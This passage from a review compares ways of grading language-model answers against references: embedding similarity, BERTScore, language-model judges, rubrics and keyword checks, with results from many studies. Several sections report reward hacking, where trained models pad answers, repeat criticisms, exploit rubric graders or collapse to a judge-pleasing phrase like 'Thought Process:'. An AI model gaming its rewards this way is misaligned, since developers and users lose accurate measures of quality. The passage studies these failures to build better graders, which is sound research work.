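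The model received this reward only if the document also followed its prompt, which specified details such as keywords and length. Xu and colleagues checked this with GPT-4o and a simple length test. They then removed this condition in an experiment on medical abstracts, run without privacy noise. To test the artificial text's usefulness, they trained two small language models on it and measured how often the models correctly predicted the next token in real abstracts.

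| Measure | With the prompt condition | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity to the real abstracts | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Next-token accuracy, GPT-2 | 38.3% | 36.9% |
| Next-token accuracy, small BERT | 17.5% | 16.3% |

As similarity rose, usefulness fell. The artificial abstracts scored 0.56, higher than the real abstracts' 0.54 on the same measure, so the artificial ones had become more typical of the collection than its own members. The algebra of MBR would predict this, because a document's average cosine similarity to a collection depends on how closely its embedding points in the collection's average direction. The reward is therefore highest for text that resembles everything in the collection a little.

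The damage was limited. GPT-2 still did better with this text than with the untrained generator's text (33.0%), though the small BERT did slightly worse than it had with the untrained generator's text (16.9%). In early trials, a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model didn't solve the problem, because it also kept the model from learning to resemble the collection.

Padding can also raise a similarity score. BERTScore's recall depends only on the best match for each word piece of the reference. A longer candidate keeps every old match and may add better ones, so apart from the effect of context on the vectors, extra text can raise recall but not lower it. Extra text that matches the reference poorly lowers precision, but repeating text that matches well can raise it. Suppose five word pieces of a candidate match perfectly and five match at 0.6, so precision is 0.80. Repeating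 the five perfect ones raises precision to 13/15, or 0.87, and leaves recall the same, so F1 rises even though the candidate contains nothing new.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, saw both kinds of exploitation. They trained models to compare and criticise two answers, and rewarded them for matching a human's criticisms. A language model, not an embedding model, extracted the points of each critique and measured how well they matched. When the reward was based on recall, the trained model produced far too many criticisms, and its reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. F1 worked better at first, but in longer runs the model began repeating identical criticisms, so Wang and colleagues changed the scoring prompt to check for repetition first. Embedding models don't usually take such instructions, so a developer using one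 would need a separate check for length and repetition.

### False facts and sameness

None of these training experiments directly tested whether an embedding reward leads a model to make more false claims or give less varied answers. *Shaping Explanations* counted correct options but not false steps in the explanations. In Li and colleagues' study, GPT-4 rated factuality together with clarity, relevance and other qualities, so its ratings could hide a change in any one of them. The study also measured how often an answer repeats its own word pairs. This rate hardly changed after training on BERTScore (from 4.7% to 4.6%), but it doesn't show whether different answers to the same prompt became more alike.

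There are reasons to expect both effects. With a single reference, a copy of it gets the highest possible similarity score, so a good answer in different words always scores lower. If a false near-copy outscores a true paraphrase, as in many of the constructed tests, training will favour the near-copy whenever the model produces one.

Researchers could test this directly by training one copy of a model on similarity alone and another on similarity plus a fact check, using the same references and number of steps. Before and after training, each copy would write perhaps 20 answers to each of several hundred new prompts. People would count the false statements in a sample of answers without knowing which copy wrote them, and the researchers would measure how much the 20 answers to each prompt differ in content. That measurement should not use the embedding model that supplied the reward.

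## Comparisons with judges, rubrics and word overlap

Embedding similarity is one of several ways to grade an answer against a reference. A language model can also read the two together, an evaluator can turn the reference's content into a rubric (a list of separate criteria), or a program can search the candidate answer for the reference's keywords. The useful comparisons test these methods on the same task.

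### Several graders on the same answers

*A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveys 67 papers on estimating a model's uncertainty, a field where researchers need some way to mark answers right or wrong. To do this, 26 papers used language-model judges, 19 used word overlap and 11 used semantic similarity. Of the 61 papers with automatic marking, only 14 checked it against human labels.

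Ilia and Aziz then compared graders on four small models' answers to 300 questions. Judges and semantic similarity tended to agree best with the human labels, but similarity did so only at some cut-offs. Word overlap was just as sensitive to the cut-off. On one model's answers to trivia questions, ROUGE-L was a good grader at a cut-off of 0.1 and a mediocre one at 0.3.

Their measure, F1, favours lenient cut-offs. It combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the grader accepts. If 70% of answers are right, a grader that accepts every answer catches no wrong ones but still gets an F1 of 0.82, well above the 0.7 that Ilia and Aziz count as good.

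For the German legal solutions in *BenGER*, a judge that received the task, the reference and the solution correlated with human marks at 0.76. With 45 solutions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.60 to 0.86. Human graders also disagree with each other. In a study that *BenGER* cites, 23 graders marked 15 beginner-level law exams, and the highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18.

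Two grading methods can also rank systems similarly but differ in how far apart they score them. *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for continuing stories, scored 32 system configurations with BERTScore and with a panel of three judges. The two rankings correlated at 0.70, but on a ten-point scale BERTScore ranged only from 8.02 to 9.08, while the judges' scores ranged from 3.30 to 9.39.

### How a judge can notice a changed number

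*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a medical question that shows how a judge can use a reference answer. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severely acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The reference calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (a unit of chemical amount) but recommends about 150 mEq for safety. Suppose a candidate answer copies the reference but changes the recommendation to 450 mEq.

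An embedding model processes only the candidate answer, so it has no indication that the question asks for the dose, which is one figure in a text of over a hundred words.

A judge has the question, the reference and the candidate in one prompt, so when it processes "450" in the candidate, its attention mechanism can draw directly on "150" in the reference and "how much" in the question. It can identify 780 as a step in the calculation in both texts, and detect that the recommended doses differ and that this difference determines whether the answer is right. It can also accept a correct answer that splits the dose into two portions of 75 mEq.

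The cross-encoder SAS reads the two texts together but still estimates only their similarity, so reading them together isn't enough by itself. A grader's accuracy seems to depend more on what it learns to predict than on its size. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) trained a small encoder to decide whether an answer is correct given a reference, and the encoder matched the best language-model judges in the comparison. GPT-4o-mini on HaluEval and TruthfulQA's fine-tuned judge were also more accurate than similarity scores, which is consistent with this.

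A judge can still overlook the dose if its instructions are vague. The reference-based prompt that Gunjal and colleagues used combines accuracy, completeness, coherence and helpfulness into one rating from 1 to 10, so a fluent, complete answer with one wrong figure could get an 8.

### Turning the reference into a rubric

A rubric gives the dose a line of its own. For the bicarbonate question, one essential criterion is that the response recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours. In the simpler of two methods, a judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion j (cⱼ is 1 or 0), and the reward is the weighted share it meets:

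reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Rubric scoring can still rank a wrong near-copy of the reference first, even when the judge marks every criterion correctly. The example rubric has two essential criteria (weight 1.0 each), three important ones (0.7 each), one optional one (0.3) and one pitfall to avoid (0.9), for a total of 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. A one-line answer that gives only the correct dose scores at most 1.9/5.3, or 0.36.

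The second method, which worked better, shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for a single rating, so the judge can treat a wrong dose as decisive. Gunjal and colleagues used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. They tested on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge without a reference | 23.9% |
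| Judge comparing the answer with a reference | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from the reference | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |

A reference or a rubric alone added about 8 points, and both together added 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly surpasses the reference-based judge, but the gap is 0.3 points. The "up to 31%" gain in their abstract is over a judge with no reference.

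HealthBench suits the method because it also grades answers with rubrics. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and graded the final test, so any weakness it has as a grader could have raised both the rewards and the test scores.

Gunjal and colleagues ran an experiment closer to the near-copy tests. They took 3,027 answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model make each one worse, for example by adding a subtle medical error or removing a warning. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric than without one, and the smallest judges improved most.

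### The same reference as a reward and as a source of criteria

Li, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, got a less clear result. They generated about 100,000 questions from web documents, each with a reference answer and a rubric, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on them with four different rewards. A language model did the grading in all four, so the reference-based reward was not an embedding score, although the judge did rate how similar the answer was to the reference.

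| Reward | HealthBench | IFEval | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no reference or rubric | 44.43 | 34.20 | 49.53 |
| One general rubric for all questions | 45.97 | 45.66 | 51.79 |
| Similarity to the reference, rated by a judge | 50.13 | 10.54 | 46.25 |
| Rubric for each question | 41.45 | 54.88 | 52.69 |

IFEval uses a program to check whether an answer follows instructions about things like length, format and required keywords. Li and colleagues suggest that similarity to a reference works when a good answer has to cover particular content, as in medicine, and fails when the answer has to meet explicit constraints.

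The reference answers alone can't explain the IFEval score of 10.54, because a model trained to copy the same answers scored 46.41. Something about rewarding similarity must have caused the low score. That score also accounts for almost all of the difference in the averages. Over the other six benchmarks, the reference reward averages 52.2 and the question-specific rubric 52.3.

The two studies disagree on HealthBench. Rubrics beat the reference-based judge by 4 points in Gunjal and colleagues' study but lost to it by almost 9 in *ARES*. Gunjal and colleagues trained on prompts like HealthBench's, which may explain part of the difference. The form of the reward evidently matters less than how well its content fits the task.

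### Checking parts of the reference by program

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, break up the reference so that no model has to grade during training. Beforehand, a language model lists the key points of the reference and picks out short keywords for each, about 15% of the text in all. It also writes small programs that check features of style, such as length and formatting. During training, the content score for one key point is

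length of the longest common subsequence / larger of the two keyword counts

The longest common subsequence is the longest series of keywords that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The denominator discourages padding. If the reference has four keywords and a candidate lists those four in order twice, the score is 4/8, or 0.5. When Jiang and colleagues scored answers only by the share of keywords present, the model wrote very long answers to include more of them, and its benchmark average fell from 31.1 to 17.8.

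They compared their reward with others on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions, using models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and timed each reward on the smaller one:

| Training | 3B average | 7B average | Extra time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the references | 26.7 | 36.3 | – |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 0.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with a rubric | 28.3 | 37.2 | 6.1% |
| Reward model, no reference | 28.8 | 37.3 | 8.3% |
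| Keywords and style checks | 31.1 | 39.8 | 0.7% |

BLEU did much worse here than in *BLEUBERI*, where it came close to a reward model. Jiang and colleagues did not try an embedding reward, so the table shows only that checking selected parts of a reference can work better than comparing all its wording.

Keyword matching catches a changed dose if the dose is among the keywords, but it can miss a negation or reject a correct paraphrase. With the keywords "chocolate", "toxic" and "dogs", the false answer "Chocolate is not toxic to dogs" scores 1 and the correct answer "Cocoa poisons canines" scores 0. Jiang and colleagues used three references per prompt to allow for other wordings, but this raised the average by only 0.4.

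### When plain word overlap beat embeddings

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) compare similarity measures while keeping everything else the same. They have a small language model guess which instruction produced an answer, and grade the answer by how close the guess is to the real instruction. If the question is which animal symbolises the United States and the answer is pandas, the guess is likely to mention China.

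Each method measured the similarity between the guessed and real instructions to pick the best of four answers, where random choice succeeds 25% of the time. Word-level F1 succeeded 37.4% of the time, BERTScore 36.1%, ratings from Qwen3-32B 31.8%, and the cosine of RoBERTa-Large embeddings 27.7%.

Wang and colleagues offer three reasons. First, a poor answer often leads to a related but different instruction, such as one to give an overview of the French Revolution instead of three of its causes, and the two have similar embeddings. Second, instructions are short, which makes word overlap more stable. Third, their meaning often depends on exact names, and different names such as "New York City" and "Los Angeles" have similar embeddings.

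The lead over BERTScore is small, and it reversed for one of the four models that made the guesses. The lead over RoBERTa-Large is much larger, but that network was not trained for similarity, and such training nearly doubled BERTScore's correlation on the hardest SQuAD pairs. The reasons should still apply to short reference answers built around a name or a figure. They apply less well to paragraphs, where a correct answer can share few words with the reference.

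### What judges and rubrics get wrong

How well a judge works depends a lot on the task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 studies in which the correlation between judges and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. The wording of the prompt matters too. In the backward-inference study, when small Llama models ranked four answers directly, they picked the best one 18.2% to 21.9% of the time depending on the prompt, and all three prompts scored below chance.

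Judges also tend to be lenient. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a language-model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers, while a rule-based checker accepted none. Some judges approve a response containing only a colon. In one training run with a judge easily swayed by opening phrases, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

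Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how a model learns to exploit a rubric grader in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as grader. Every 25 steps, three frontier models checked the criteria that the grader had newly credited. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

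About a fifth of the answers wrongly given credit were on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. Embeddings fail in the same way, so replacing them with a weak judge can leave the same problem in place.

Using a better grader didn't fix the rubric's flaws. The three frontier models preferred the trained medical model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, training had raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Around 90% of the rubric weight rewarded an answer for including something, and very little penalised false or superfluous content. All of these judgments came from models, but the longer answers also contained more incorrect claims.

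Judges can also reward length when they have no rubric, as GPT-4 seems to have done in the PrefBERT study. But the frontier models in the rubric study marked long answers down when they had no rubric, so the preference for length depends on the judge and its instructions.

Using a judge during training can add little time. In the timings by Jiang and colleagues, the rubric judge made each step only 6% longer, because generating the answers took most of the time. These timings leave out the fees for using GPT-4o-mini. Stronger graders cost more, which is one reason developers settle for weak ones. When the answers already exist, grading accounts for nearly all the time and expense. *BERT-as-a-Judge* takes about 200 milliseconds per answer on a laptop processor, or 33 minutes for 10,000 answers. In the medical-exam study, the similarity reward was cheaper than the judge-based one and produced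 better explanations.

### Whether a generic score is worth keeping

Many practitioners would drop these scores altogether. *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (AI Evals FAQ, 2025) answers no for most applications. It recommends studying an application's actual errors and then writing a pass-or-fail test for each kind. For example, an assistant for estate agents might suggest viewings that aren't available or confuse two types of client. A line of code can catch the first error and a judge can catch the second, but a similarity score would catch neither. The guide still accepts cosine similarity for search and for measuring how varied a set of outputs is.

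This is sound advice for deciding whether a single answer is good, but the score can still help a team compare versions of a system. It costs almost nothing to run, and a fixed embedding model always gives the same text the same score, so the team can rerun it on the same questions after every change. Suppose the change in score per question has a standard deviation of 0.08. Over 400 questions, the average change has a standard error of 0.004, so a fall of 0.01 is unlikely to be chance.

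Such a fall in similarity shows that the answers have moved away from the references. They may be worse, or they may only be longer, as Bing Chat's were when BERTScore ranked it last. An alarm based on similarity would catch a system that has started to apologise or answer the wrong question, but it would probably miss one that has started to get doses wrong. None of these studies measured how many real regressions such an alarm catches.

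### Combining the graders

A natural way to combine these methods is to filter out irrelevant answers by similarity, check numbers and names exactly, and use a judge for the rest. The earlier results give some idea of how much each stage would contribute.

The similarity filter would save few calls to the judge. In the test of five question-answering systems, about 28% of answers were wrong and at most 6% of those were irrelevant, so the filter would remove less than 2% of all answers. It is more useful where a system often fails to find the right material.

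The exact check would save far more judging if it were used to accept answers. On the same questions, the reference appeared word for word in 80% of right answers and 4% of wrong ones. Accepting every answer that contains it would settle 59% of all answers, 98% of them correctly, and leave 41% for the judge.

An answer should not be rejected just because it fails an exact check. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognise only 35% to 58% of right answers to general science questions, mostly because of differences in form. Exact checks can also accept wrong answers. One mathematics checker has a bug that makes it accept answers that are off by one whenever the reference is 10,000 or more. In long answers, a program can find the right figure in a sentence stating that the figure is wrong.

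This order does not correct for a lenient judge. In the mathematics example, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers, and the language-model judge rejected 16.2%. If an answer passes when either accepts it, at most 10.4% of right answers fail, but the judge still lets through 33.6% of the wrong ones. If both must accept it, no wrong answer passes, and between 16.2% and 26.6% of right ones fail. By one estimate in the review, nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones, so adding more judges helps less than one might expect.

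Researchers have tested only parts of this chain of similarity filter, exact check and judge. Jiang and colleagues successfully used keywords with style checks as a training reward. *Shaping Explanations* combined embedding similarity with an exact check of the final option, and the model's explanations improved. Frias combined cosine similarity with word overlap, which worked on one set of instructions but failed on the next.
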